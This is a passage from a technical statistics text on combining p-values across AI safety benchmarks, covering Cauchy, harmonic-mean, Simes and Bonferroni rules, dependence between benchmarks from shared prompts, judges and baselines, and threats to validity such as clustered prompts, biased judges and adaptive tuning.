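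The excess is largest at moderate correlations. With 400 tests at the 5% level, the Cauchy test's rate was 4.9% at zero correlation, 9.7% at 0.4 and 7.0% at 0.8. The rate falls again at high correlations because the tests become nearly identical, and the Cauchy test is exact for identical tests. The harmonic mean's rate was 8.4% at zero correlation and 11.4% at 0.4. Wilson's formula predicts almost exactly that 8.4% when the harmonic mean is read directly as a p-value, without adjustment, so much of the excess comes from the missing adjustment and not from dependence.

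*Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test* (Ota, 2026) explains why small significance levels are safer. In its model, the statistics of one-sided tests share a single random factor, so every pair has the same correlation ρ. When the factor is high, it raises every statistic a little, and the average T shifts upwards by an amount that grows with the number of tests. A shift of 2 or 3 matters at the 5% level, where the Cauchy test rejects when T exceeds 6.3, but hardly matters at the 0.1% level, where the threshold is 318.

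Ota proves that when the correlation ρ shrinks as K grows, the false-alarm rate at a fixed level approaches the intended rate only if ρ(ln K)³ tends to zero. If that quantity grows without bound, the rate approaches one half. The increase can be very slow. Yang and Xue report a rate of 6.8% for 400 tests with a correlation of 0.2. Ota also proposes a corrected reference distribution, that of a Cauchy variable plus a normal one with standard deviation 0.60 · √ρ · (ln K)^1.5. In the running example, the corrected p-value is still about 0.017 at correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. But the correction needs a value for ρ, as Brown's does, and it is only a rough guide for ten benchmarks because Ota derived it for many weakly correlated tests.

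Yang and Xue only simulated suites of 100 or more tests. The Cauchy method is exact with one test, and its false-alarm rate at a correlation of 0.5 rose steadily from 100 tests to 800. For ten benchmarks with that correlation, the rate at the 5% level is therefore probably between 5% and 8.7%. That is far below Fisher's 18%, but it is an estimate for only one kind of dependence.

### When the model does well on one benchmark

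The Cauchy test has another weakness that matters for safety benchmarks, which is that it turns p-values above one half into negative numbers, and very large ones when the p-value is close to 1. Suppose the model had done better on benchmark 10, where the limit is 5%, and had given 8 harmful responses to 400 prompts. The p-value from a test for a breach would then be 0.9994, which transforms to about −513. The other nine transformed values add up to only 186, so the combined p-value would rise from 0.017 to 0.99.

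With no harmful responses, the p-value would be exactly 1. Its transformed value would be minus infinity, and the combined p-value would be 1 even if the model had failed every other benchmark. Yang and Xue exclude this case by assuming that every p-value lies strictly between 0 and 1. But a safety evaluator should expect a model to behave safely on some benchmarks and unsafely on others. The harmonic mean doesn't have this problem, because a p-value of 1 contributes a reciprocal of 1. Replacing benchmark 10's p-value with 1 leaves the running example's harmonic mean at 0.017. Yang and Xue also describe a "half-Cauchy" variant that avoids negative values in a similar way.

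Negative values also make the Cauchy test conservative when the individual tests are negatively correlated. In a simulation where neighbouring tests had a correlation of −0.9, the Cauchy test rejected in about 2% of runs at the 5% level.

### The dispute over Wilson's error rates

Wilson's 2019 paper also claims that the harmonic mean can show which groups of tests contain a real effect while controlling the family-wise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. The claimed control is "strong", meaning that it holds even when some of the null hypotheses are false. An evaluator would need strong control to say which part of a suite contains the breach.

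The original rule was too lenient. Wilson (2019) identified two errors in a correction issued the same year. The paper had set a group's threshold by the number of tests in the group instead of the number in the whole analysis. It had also converted the harmonic mean to a p-value before adjusting for the group's size instead of after. Version 1.0 of Wilson's software contained both errors, and version 2.0 still contained the second, which version 3.0 fixed. Neither error affected the test that combines all the p-values at once.

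Under the corrected rule, the evaluator multiplies the full suite's threshold by a group's share of the weight and compares the group's harmonic mean with the result. For benchmarks 1 to 5 in the running example, the harmonic mean is 0.010 and the threshold is 0.5 × 0.040 = 0.020, so the evaluator can claim a breach in that group. For benchmarks 6 to 10, the harmonic mean is 0.070, above the same threshold. Benchmarks 2 to 10 have a harmonic mean of 0.027, below their threshold of 0.036, so the method gives evidence of a breach even without benchmark 1, which Holm's procedure can't do.

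In exchange, it is harder to name a single benchmark. The threshold for one benchmark out of ten is 0.1 × 0.040 = 0.004, compared with Bonferroni's 0.005. Benchmark 1's p-value, also 0.004, is right at the lower threshold.

Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols raised this problem in a published comment, which also alleged four errors in Wilson's original paper. Their main evidence was a simulation with a dependence parameter of 0.2, in which all the null hypotheses were true and Wilson's adjusted test rejected in 9% of runs at the 5% level. Replying in *Trade-offs in Model Averaging Using Multilevel Tests* (2019), Wilson accepted the 9% figure and called it an important limitation, but denied that it revealed an error. Wilson argued that the method is robust to dependence as the level approaches zero, "but not necessarily at α = 0.05", and conceded that the original paper might not have qualified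 its statement enough.

The two sides therefore agree that a harmonic mean test at the 5% level can have a false-alarm rate near 9% under quite mild dependence, which is the point that matters for a safety evaluation. The corrections to the group rule don't change this, because the rate already exceeds 5% when the test combines every p-value.

### The price for validity

Chen and colleagues measure what an evaluator gives up by refusing to make assumptions about dependence. They define the price for validity as

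(threshold under an assumed dependence) / (threshold valid under any dependence)

For example, if ten benchmarks are independent, the arithmetic mean of their p-values is below 0.35 in 5% of suites when the model is exactly at every limit. The threshold valid under any dependence is 0.025, so the price is 14. Applying the definition to ten benchmarks at the 5% level gives:

| Rule | Price if independent | Price if identical |
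|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1.02 | 10 |
| Simes | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Cauchy | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Geometric mean | 11 | 2.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 14 | 2 |

When the price is high, an evaluator who knew the dependence could use a much more lenient threshold, and a wrong assumption about dependence does more damage. Bonferroni's rule has a very low price if the benchmarks are independent and a high one if they are identical. The arithmetic mean has the opposite pattern. The harmonic, Cauchy and Simes rules have moderate prices in both cases, and these grow only in proportion to ln K when K is large. At the 1% level with 400 tests, the price is 9.1 for the Cauchy test and 6.6 for Simes.

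Chen and colleagues combined 3,170 p-values from a study of breast cancer genes, then removed the smallest one at a time until the combined result was no longer significant at the 5% level. Every rule valid under any dependence lost significance after one or two removals. With thresholds for independent tests, Simes's rule stayed significant for about 20 removals, the Cauchy test for 70, the harmonic mean for 110 and Fisher's method for 400. Nobody can tell from these p-values alone how many of the extra removals reflect real effects and how many come from wrongly assuming independence.

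### Is the extra power worth the risk?

*Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, Wang and Rustamov, 2020) makes the best case for the lenient thresholds. Wilson and colleagues simulated 1,000 equally correlated tests 10,000 times at the 5% level. With Wilson's threshold, the harmonic mean's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%, though it was somewhat too high at correlations from 0.2 to 0.6. The method had more power than Bonferroni's rule when there were many weak effects, and similar or slightly lower power when there was one strong effect. With Vovk and Wang's thresholds, the harmonic mean usually had less power than Bonferroni's rule. Wilson and colleagues conclude that protecting against every form of dependence sacrifices too much power to be directly useful.

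The running example supports part of this argument, because even the improved version of the calibrated harmonic mean gives a larger p-value than Bonferroni's 0.040. An evaluator who wanted protection against arbitrary dependence would have done better to choose Bonferroni's rule in advance.

But in the same paper, Wilson and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 tests at a 1% level, the worst-case false-alarm rate with Wilson's threshold is 6.2 times the intended rate. This figure is too low because they use ln K as the worst-case multiplier. With the exact multiplier of 10.1, the rate is about nine times the intended one. Their simulations also cover only one form of dependence, in which every pair of tests is equally correlated.

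Simes's rule is often a better compromise. It gives a combined p-value of 0.040 in the running example. For one-sided tests whose test statistics are normal with non-negative correlations, its false-alarm rate is guaranteed not to exceed 5% when testing at the 5% level, not just in the limit of very small significance levels. Chen and colleagues found that it controlled the false-alarm rate at every correlation they simulated, while the harmonic mean and Cauchy methods sometimes exceeded the intended rate. In Wilson and colleagues' simulations, the harmonic mean often had noticeably more power than Simes's rule when effects were widespread, but part of this advantage came from its higher false-alarm rate, and the rest shrank as the correlation rose.

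When ten benchmarks each give a p-value of 0.03, Bonferroni's rule gives 0.30 and twice the average gives 0.06, so neither rejects at the 5% level. Simes's rule and the harmonic mean both give 0.03. If the evaluator can justify assuming positive dependence, Simes's rule is enough to reject, and the harmonic mean adds nothing. Without that justification, neither method's 0.03 is a valid p-value.

### Use with language models

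Ackerman and colleagues' evaluation framework at IBM uses the harmonic mean to combine p-values across datasets. It first tests each pair of models on each dataset, choosing the test automatically. When two models answer the same examples, for instance, it uses a paired t-test for numerical scores and McNemar's test for pass/fail scores. These tests account for the dependence between the two models' answers, but they don't show how the p-values from different datasets depend on one another.

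Before further analysis, the framework adjusts the p-values for the number of model pairs with the Holm–Šidák procedure. Ackerman and colleagues write that this controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence. Holm's procedure does, but the Šidák version doesn't quite, because its thresholds are slightly looser. The difference is negligible in practice. With 15 models (105 pairs), the worst-case error rate is 5.13% instead of 5%.

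The validity of the harmonic mean is less certain. In the code-completion example, each of the four programming languages has its own dataset, so the four p-values may well be only weakly dependent, in which case Wilson's threshold is reasonable. An evaluator who wanted guaranteed validity could multiply the harmonic mean of four p-values by 3.2. The tests are two-sided by default, so a small combined p-value could arise because one model is better at C# and the other at Python. The framework's signed effect sizes help distinguish this case from a consistent advantage.

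The DHP study of language models as graders has a more serious problem, because its tests share data and its formula divides the harmonic mean by the number of tests. Applied to ten identical tests at the 5% level, that formula would reject a true null hypothesis half the time. With ten independent tests it would do so at least 61% of the time, because a single p-value at or below 1/11 is enough for rejection. In the running example the formula gives 0.0017, a tenth of the harmonic mean of 0.017. The evaluator would still need to multiply the harmonic mean itself by 4.56 to make the result valid under any dependence.

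## How dependent are the results of different safety benchmarks?

How the benchmarks' p-values vary together determines whether an evaluator can use Simes's rule or another method less strict than calibrated averaging. Most published correlations between safety benchmarks describe how scores vary from one model to another, but the combined test depends on how a single model's p-values vary together by chance.

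### Correlation across models and dependence for one model

Suppose an evaluator draws two non-overlapping random samples of 400 prompts each from a pool of 100,000. She tests twenty models on both samples, and their true harm rates are spread evenly from 1% to 30%. Models with higher rates do worse on both samples, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.96.

If a single model's true rate is exactly at the 5% limit, its two p-values are independent. The first sample may by chance contain unusually many prompts that the model answers harmfully, but this doesn't affect the second sample. Each test raises a false alarm with probability 4.8%, and both do so with probability 0.23%. The correlation of 0.96 comes entirely from differences between models, and the combined test concerns only one model.

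P-values can also be dependent in ways that correlations across models don't reveal. Suppose the evaluator measures an older model's harm rate once and subtracts it from every new model's rate on every benchmark. Subtracting a constant doesn't change any correlation across models. But if the older model's measured rate was too low by chance, each new model looks worse than it should on every benchmark, and all its p-values are lower as a result.

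### Shared prompts

Let benchmark 1 have n₁ prompts and benchmark 2 have n₂, with m prompts in common, and let S₁ and S₂ be the numbers of harmful responses. Assume that both benchmarks use the same response and the same label for each shared prompt, that scores on different prompts are independent, and that each score has variance σ². Only the shared prompts contribute to both counts, so

Var(S₁) = n₁σ², Var(S₂) = n₂σ², Cov(S₁, S₂) = mσ²

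Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives

correlation = m/√(n₁n₂)

The results of two 400-prompt benchmarks that share 200 prompts have a correlation of 200/400 = 0.5. The correlation is also 0.5 when a 400-prompt benchmark contains every prompt of a 100-prompt benchmark.

Near-duplicate prompts have a smaller effect. If 200 prompts in one benchmark are rewordings of 200 in the other, and the scores within each pair have a correlation of 0.6, the counts have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

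Fresh responses to the shared prompts also reduce the correlation, because the benchmarks then share only the variance that comes from the choice of prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) helps to estimate that share by measuring how scores change when the same prompts are sent repeatedly to the same endpoints, the interfaces through which providers serve models. On Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, the median endpoint's scores differed between runs on 2.8% of items. Two runs of a prompt with harm probability p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one score, so the average variance from the responses is 0.014. At a harm rate of 5%, the total variance is 0.0475, and the choice of prompts accounts for about 70% of it. With 200 of 400 prompts shared and fresh responses, the correlation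 would be about 0.35.

Well-known safety benchmarks seem to share few prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) built its dataset from 1,973 prompts taken from five benchmarks: 200 from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench, 440 from SORRY-Bench, 500 from OR-Bench-Hard and 313 from StrongREJECT. Removing prompts that appeared in more than one benchmark cut only 27, leaving 1,946. Even if all 27 were shared by the two smallest sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the correlation between those sets would be 0.11.

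Some benchmarks reuse prompts by design. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful behaviours, of which 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a competition dataset that HarmBench later included. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed a version of HarmBench with 400 items. The formula gives JailbreakBench a correlation of at most 27/√(100 × 400), or about 0.14, with HarmBench, and 0.08 with AdvBench. These counts may miss rewordings of the same request.

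### Shared responses, judges and baselines

Scoring one set of responses with several judges creates much stronger dependence. Suppose two judges score the same 400 responses from a model with a 5% harm rate. Like the judge in the first section, each catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Even if the judges make their mistakes independently, their flag counts have a correlation of 0.53, because both flag most of the harmful responses. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the correlation is higher.

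When one judge scores several benchmarks, the p-values become dependent if the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates and uses the same estimate for every benchmark. If the evaluator instead knows the error rates exactly, and the judge scores each response separately, a mistake on one benchmark doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

For example, the evaluator might estimate the judge's false positive rate from 500 harmless responses that people have labelled, and use it to set the limit on flags for every benchmark. If the true rate is 3%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points. An estimate that is too low makes the limit too strict on every benchmark. The share of flagged responses in a benchmark of 400 has its own standard error of about 1.3 points, so the shared error gives each pair of benchmarks a correlation of about 0.24. Larger benchmarks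 raise this correlation because they reduce only the separate errors. With 4,000 responses per benchmark, it would be about 0.76.

A common baseline works in a similar way. Suppose each test compares the new model's harm rate on n prompts with the same measurement of an older model on n_B other prompts. If all the scores have equal variance, every pair of comparisons has a correlation of

n/(n + n_B)

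The correlation from a shared baseline is 0.5 when the two samples are the same size and 0.2 when the baseline sample is four times as large. If the evaluator instead tests the older model separately on each benchmark's own prompts, the baseline creates no dependence between benchmarks.

The system that serves the model can also make benchmark results dependent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one endpoint's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, differed from its scores two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when ordinary variation would have produced about 2%. If a provider changes that system partway through an evaluation, the change can affect every benchmark run afterwards.

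### Negative dependence

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give a model a higher score for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives a higher score for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more requests of both kinds therefore does better on the first two and worse on the third. Across the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with ability on the other two (between −0.77 and −0.67). For a single model, though, the p-values are still independent if the benchmarks use separate prompts and share no other source of chance variation.

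Real negative dependence arises when the same responses count towards both kinds of failure. Suppose an evaluator sends 400 borderline requests to a model and scores each response as harmful, as an unnecessary refusal, or as acceptable. No response can be both harmful and a refusal, so an unusually high count of one tends to go with a low count of the other. If the two failures have probabilities a and b, the correlation between their counts is

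−√(ab/((1 − a)(1 − b)))

This is only −0.08 when a is 5% and b is 10%, but −0.67 when both are 40%. A shared judge can create negative dependence even between benchmarks with different prompts. If the evaluator's calibration underestimates how often the judge wrongly labels responses as refusals, the evaluator will overestimate a model's refusal rate on an over-refusal benchmark and underestimate its compliance rate on a harm benchmark.

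*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives two further examples that apply to model evaluations. The first is disjoint random samples from a fixed population. If the evaluator wants to know the harm rate in one particular pool of N prompts, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the harm rates measured in two disjoint samples of n prompts have a correlation of −n/(N − n). With samples of 400, this is −0.004 for a pool of 100,000 and −0.67 for a pool of 1,000. The second is comparisons between neighbours in a sequence. If a laboratory compares each version of a model with the one before it, a middle version is the new model in one comparison and the baseline in the next, so a chance rise in its measured harm rate makes the first comparison look worse and the second look better. With equal sample sizes and variances, the two comparisons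 have a correlation of −0.5.

Negative dependence removes the usual guarantee for Simes's rule. Chi and colleagues cite an example with two negatively correlated normal test statistics in which the false-alarm rate at the 5% level is about 5.01%. They also prove that the excess is never large under weak negative dependence. This condition means that, for any group of benchmarks and any level, the p-values are no more likely to all fall at or below that level than if they were independent.

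The proof starts from the fact that Simes's rule rejects only if, for some k, at least k p-values are at or below kα/K. There are C(K, k) groups of k benchmarks. Under weak negative dependence, all the p-values in a given group fall that low with probability at most (kα/K)^k. Adding up the probabilities gives

false-alarm rate ≤ sum over k from 1 to K of C(K, k) · (kα/K)^k

The first term is α and the others shrink quickly. At the 5% level, the bound is 5.25% for two benchmarks and 5.5% for ten. Testing at the 4.54% level keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for any number of benchmarks. The running example's Simes p-value of 0.040 is below that threshold, so the evaluator could still reject the global null if the ten p-values were weakly negatively dependent.

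A suite that mixes harm and over-refusal benchmarks is harder to handle, because some pairs may be positively correlated and others negatively. For jointly normal statistics whose correlations have mixed signs, Chi and colleagues prove only that the false-alarm rate is no higher than intended in the limit of very small significance levels. They conjecture that a bound like the one above also holds at ordinary levels. Without a proof, the false-alarm rate for ten benchmarks at the 5% level is only guaranteed to be at most 14.6%, the bound under arbitrary dependence.

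An evaluator can often avoid the problem by applying Simes's rule separately to the harm benchmarks and the over-refusal benchmarks. She then divides each group's result by that group's share of the suite and uses the smaller value as the combined p-value. This method requires positive dependence only within each group, because the final step is a weighted form of Bonferroni's rule. If benchmarks 9 and 10 in the running example tested over-refusal, Simes's rule would give 0.032 for the other eight, and the combined p-value would be 0.032/0.8 = 0.040. If all ten p-values were 0.03, the combined p-value would be 0.0375, compared with 0.30 from Bonferroni's rule on the whole suite.

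Negative covariances reduce the variance of Fisher's statistic X², so Fisher's method at the 5% level usually gives false alarms less than 5% of the time. For two benchmarks with a correlation of −0.5, the rate is about 2.5% by Brown's approximation. Calibrated averaging and Bonferroni's rule remain valid, but averaging can lose all its power. If two p-values always added up to 1, twice their average would always be 1 and the test could never reject.

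### What studies of safety benchmarks have measured

Two of the 2026 studies use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each language model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question. The probability of a safe response is

1/(1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

where s is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the prompt separates models with different abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted this formula separately to six safety benchmarks, using between 29 and 82 models for each. They did not estimate common factors across the benchmarks, and they argue that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm and not one underlying competence.

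Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors in the responses of 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then analysed the correlations between benchmarks across the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89. The truthfulness factor, which combined TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, had almost no correlation with refusal strictness. The number of factors is uncertain, as some statistical criteria favoured two, but all of them ruled out a single safety ability.

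All these correlations are across models. The statistical model assumes that once a language model's abilities are fixed, its responses on different benchmarks are independent. A correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is therefore compatible with no dependence between one model's two p-values, so it would be a mistake to use 0.89 in Brown's correction.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effects of prompts and scoring in five harm benchmarks. They split each benchmark into its prompt set and its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and threshold), then applied every scorer to every prompt set for 13 open models. A model's unsafe rate varied more when they changed the scorer and kept the prompts fixed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when they changed the prompts and kept the scorer fixed (0.099).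 Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive because the sample is small.

Individual scorers differed widely. The scorer from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, labelled 97% of responses to its own prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer labelled about 12% unsafe for the same prompts. These standard deviations and rates come from deliberately changing how the evaluator measures harm. They matter for choosing a limit, but they aren't correlations of either kind.

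Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared how different benchmarks ranked the models within each type of harm. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. These are again correlations across models, but the dependence that matters for a combined test comes from the study's design. They generated each response once and gave it to all five scorers, so p-values from different scorers on the same prompts would share most of their chance variation. Three of the five benchmarks, in their original form, also use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so an evaluator who calibrated it once would introduce a shared error into all three.

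None of these studies estimates the correlation between one model's p-values on different benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' repeated runs come closest, but they show how much scores vary within a benchmark, not whether scores on two benchmarks vary together.

### Which conditions a suite meets

No published correlation settles the question, so the evaluator has to judge dependence from the design of the suite. Independence is a reasonable assumption for benchmarks with different prompts, fresh responses, separately calibrated judges and no common baseline. A few repeated prompts have little effect. If nothing else linked the benchmarks in the five-benchmark dataset with 27 repeats, even the arrangement of repeats that creates the most dependence would raise the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method from 5% to only about 5.4%, according to Brown's approximation. Reused responses and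 a jointly calibrated judge threaten independence much more.

Positive dependence is easier to justify when every benchmark counts the same kind of failure. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that Simes's rule is valid under positive regression dependence, which means that a higher value of one p-value never makes high values of the others less likely, jointly or individually. Benchmarks that share prompts satisfy this condition if scores on different prompts are independent and the benchmarks use the same responses and labels. Bradley Efron's 1965 theorem implies that a higher total on one benchmark makes harmful scores on its individual prompts more likely. Because the other benchmarks include some of those prompts, their totals also tend to be higher and their p-values lower. A common baseline or a shared calibration error also produces non-negative correlations between tests for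 a breach if the error shifts every benchmark in the same direction.

Public benchmarks rarely give exchangeable p-values. An evaluator could get them by drawing several random samples of equal size from one pool and scoring them all the same way.

For many real suites, the evaluator cannot verify that any of these conditions holds. A suite may include both harm and over-refusal tests, reuse some responses, and rely on one judge whose calibration error helps the model on some benchmarks and hurts it on others. Without better documentation, the evaluator needs a combination rule that is valid under arbitrary dependence, at least for the benchmarks whose dependence is unclear.

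### Repeated benchmarks

Calibrated averaging remains valid even if one benchmark is listed several times, because it allows for arbitrary dependence, but the repetition changes each benchmark's weight. The table shows the effect in the running example of listing benchmark 1 or benchmark 10 five times instead of once, for 14 entries in total.

| Rule | Each benchmark once | Benchmark 1 five times | Benchmark 10 five times |
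|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 0.138 | 0.101 | 0.270 |
| Improved arithmetic rule | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.196 |
| Bonferroni | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The repeated benchmark's weight rises from 10% to 36%. With benchmark 1 repeated, the improved arithmetic rule rejects the global null at the 5% level, although the copies contain no new evidence. That rejection is valid only if the evaluator fixed the list in advance, as with any weights. Bonferroni's rule loses power in both cases because it multiplies the smallest p-value by 14 instead of 10. Fisher's method treats the copies as new evidence, and with benchmark 1 repeated its p-value falls from 4 in 10 million to about 5 in a trillion.

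In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) measured a similar effect on model rankings. They used scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, most of them tests of capability. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and recalculated the ranking. When they ranked models by a simple average of standardised scores, the copies moved each model by 5.9 places on average. Fitting a curve to each benchmark to put the scores on a common scale reduced this to 1.9 places. They then gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, so that identical entries roughly share the weight of one, and the average movement fell to 0.6 places.

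These figures measure how much repeated benchmarks influence a ranking, not the correlation across models or the dependence between one model's p-values. A simulation in the same paper is more relevant to a combined test. When the total weight on each capability was held fixed, adding copies of benchmarks did not change the error in the estimated abilities, but adding new independent measurements reduced it. Similar descriptions are also a poor guide to dependence. In a separate collection of tasks, they helped to identify tasks that reused items, but had no clear association with the correlations that remained after Lin and Lin accounted for the models' general ability.

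Correlations across models are still useful for choosing weights. Five of the eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' suite test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so an equal average gives that behaviour 62.5% of the weight and TruthfulQA only 12.5%. To count the three factors equally, an evaluator could give each a third of the weight, split evenly among its benchmarks, which would raise TruthfulQA's share to about 17%.

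## Are the individual benchmark p-values valid to begin with?

Calibrated averaging allows any dependence between benchmarks, but it still requires each benchmark's p-value to be valid on its own. The proof for twice the average uses this requirement once, to show that E[f(p_k/α)] is at most α. If a p-value is low too often when the model meets its limit, that step fails, and no later step corrects the error.

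### Related prompts within a benchmark

The binomial calculation for the 400-prompt benchmark treats the 400 scores as independent. But many benchmarks contain groups of related prompts, such as one request in ten wordings, and a model that answers one of them harmfully is more likely to answer the others harmfully. This makes the benchmark's own p-value wrong, whereas prompts shared between benchmarks only make the p-values depend on each other, which averaging allows.

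Suppose each group has m prompts, each score has variance σ², and any two scores in a group have correlation ρ. The variance of a group's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 40 groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the bracket is 3.7, so the true standard error is √3.7 = 1.92 times the one the evaluator calculates. A test at the 5% level rejects when the harm rate is 1.64 calculated standard errors above the limit, which is 0.86 true standard errors. It therefore rejects a model exactly at the limit about 20% of the time. A test at the 0.1% level rejects such a model about 5% of the time. Corrected for the correlation, the p-value for 36 harmful responses would be roughly 0.03 instead of 0.00057, because the 400 prompts give only as much information as 108 independent ones.

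These numbers are close to those of MGSM, a real benchmark of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a within-group correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator therefore can't tell how large the error is just from knowing that the questions are grouped.

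Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how strongly the prompts in safety benchmarks cluster by meaning. They represented each prompt as a vector and scored the clustering on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means strong clustering. The three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Four parts of Garak, a tool that probes models for security weaknesses, scored between 0.73 and 0.88. They estimated from two small language models' Garak results that standard methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If each cluster of prompts counted as a single observation, a nominal 5% test would have a false-alarm rate between 7% and 24%. The true rates are probably lower, because responses to similar prompts still vary separately.

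Evidence from comparisons of many models is harder to apply to the scores of a single model. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, shuffled each model's scores among the prompts of four general benchmarks. Before shuffling, the set of models that succeeded was far more similar from prompt to prompt than it was afterward. But this happens whenever the same prompts are hard for different models, even if the prompts are an independent random sample, so it doesn't show that one model's scores are dependent. Changing the weights on the prompts also moved scores by up to 10% and rankings by up to five places. This matters more for interpreting a p-value, because a p-value calculated for one population of prompts may not hold for another.

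Repeated responses to the same prompt also form groups. Suppose an evaluator sends 40 prompts ten times each and counts 400 items. If the choice of prompts accounts for 70% of the variance, the share estimated earlier for Do-Not-Answer at a 5% harm rate, the within-group correlation is 0.7 and a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 27% of the time. Wang points out that error bars based only on the spread between repeated runs leave out the variation from the choice of prompts, so if a model always answers the same way, its score would appear to have no uncertainty.

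### Normal approximations

Evaluators often replace the binomial distribution with a normal one because, under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated benchmarks with known success rates and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on this approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Their success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but safety limits are usually close to 0, where the approximation is worse.

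The most serious failure occurs when a model gives no harmful responses. The usual formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so both the standard error and the p-value of a test for compliance are zero. With 40 prompts, a model whose true harmful-response rate is exactly at a 5% limit gives no harmful responses in 13% of runs, and the normal test clears it in those runs however strict the significance level. With 400 prompts, the test wrongly clears such a model in 6.1% of runs at the 5% significance level, which is tolerable, but in 0.9% of runs at the 0.1% level, about nine times too often.

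Errors of this kind matter most for very small p-values, and independence between benchmarks doesn't reduce them. Yang and Xue give an example in which independent test statistics exceed x with probability x^(−a), but the analyst calculates p-values from a normal distribution, whose tail shrinks much faster. With a = 3, the p-value is at or below 0.05 in 22% of cases, at or below 0.001 in 3.4%, and at or below one in a million in 0.9%. The true rate therefore rises from about 4 times the nominal rate to about 9,300 times. The money an AI agent loses in a task might have such heavy tails, though scores of 0 or 1 can't.

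### Biased judges and labels

A test can allow for the noise from a judge's random mistakes, but a constant bias shifts the results in the same direction on every benchmark the judge scores. Suppose the earlier judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses, but the evaluator believes it flags 3%. She expects it to flag 7.35% of responses from a model at the 5% limit, but the actual rate is 8.3%. With 400 responses, the nominal 5% test for a breach has a false-alarm rate of about 17%. With 4,000, the rate is over 70%, because more responses reduce the noise but not the bias. In a test for compliance, the dangerous mistake is to overestimate how much harm the judge catches.

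A benchmark's labels can also be at fault. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks for judging whether a scene in an image is safe. On one of them, MSSBench chat, the unsafe images tend to be larger. Classifying an image as unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, which matches or beats six of the seven commercial models tested. A test could therefore correctly show that a model's accuracy on such items exceeds 80% without showing that the model can recognise danger, and adding more items from the same source wouldn't help. Image size didn't reveal the labels in the other five benchmarks. There is also little sign that the leading models relied on image size. On a corrected set where the size rule does no better than chance, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%, compared with 88.4% on the original.

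### Tuning on the test

A p-value is valid for a model that the developer fixed before seeing the results. Developers often run a benchmark, change the model and run it again, so the model they later test depends partly on earlier results from the same prompts. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes such choices as a hidden form of multiple testing. The number of tests to correct for includes a test of every version the developer would have produced if the earlier results had been different.

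Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this into a bound. Suppose the feedback can lead the developer to at most N final versions, and each version's p-value would be valid if the developer had chosen that version in advance. If all N versions meet the limit, then

P(chosen version's p-value ≤ t) ≤ sum over versions of P(p-value ≤ t) ≤ Nt

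With five rounds of pass-or-fail feedback, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible feedback histories, so the final p-value can be too low by a factor of up to 32. The evaluator can correct for this by testing at 0.05/32, about 0.0016. If the developer sees the exact number of harmful responses each time, there are 401 possible results per round and about 10¹³ possible histories. The bound is then useless, although the real error may be far smaller than the bound.

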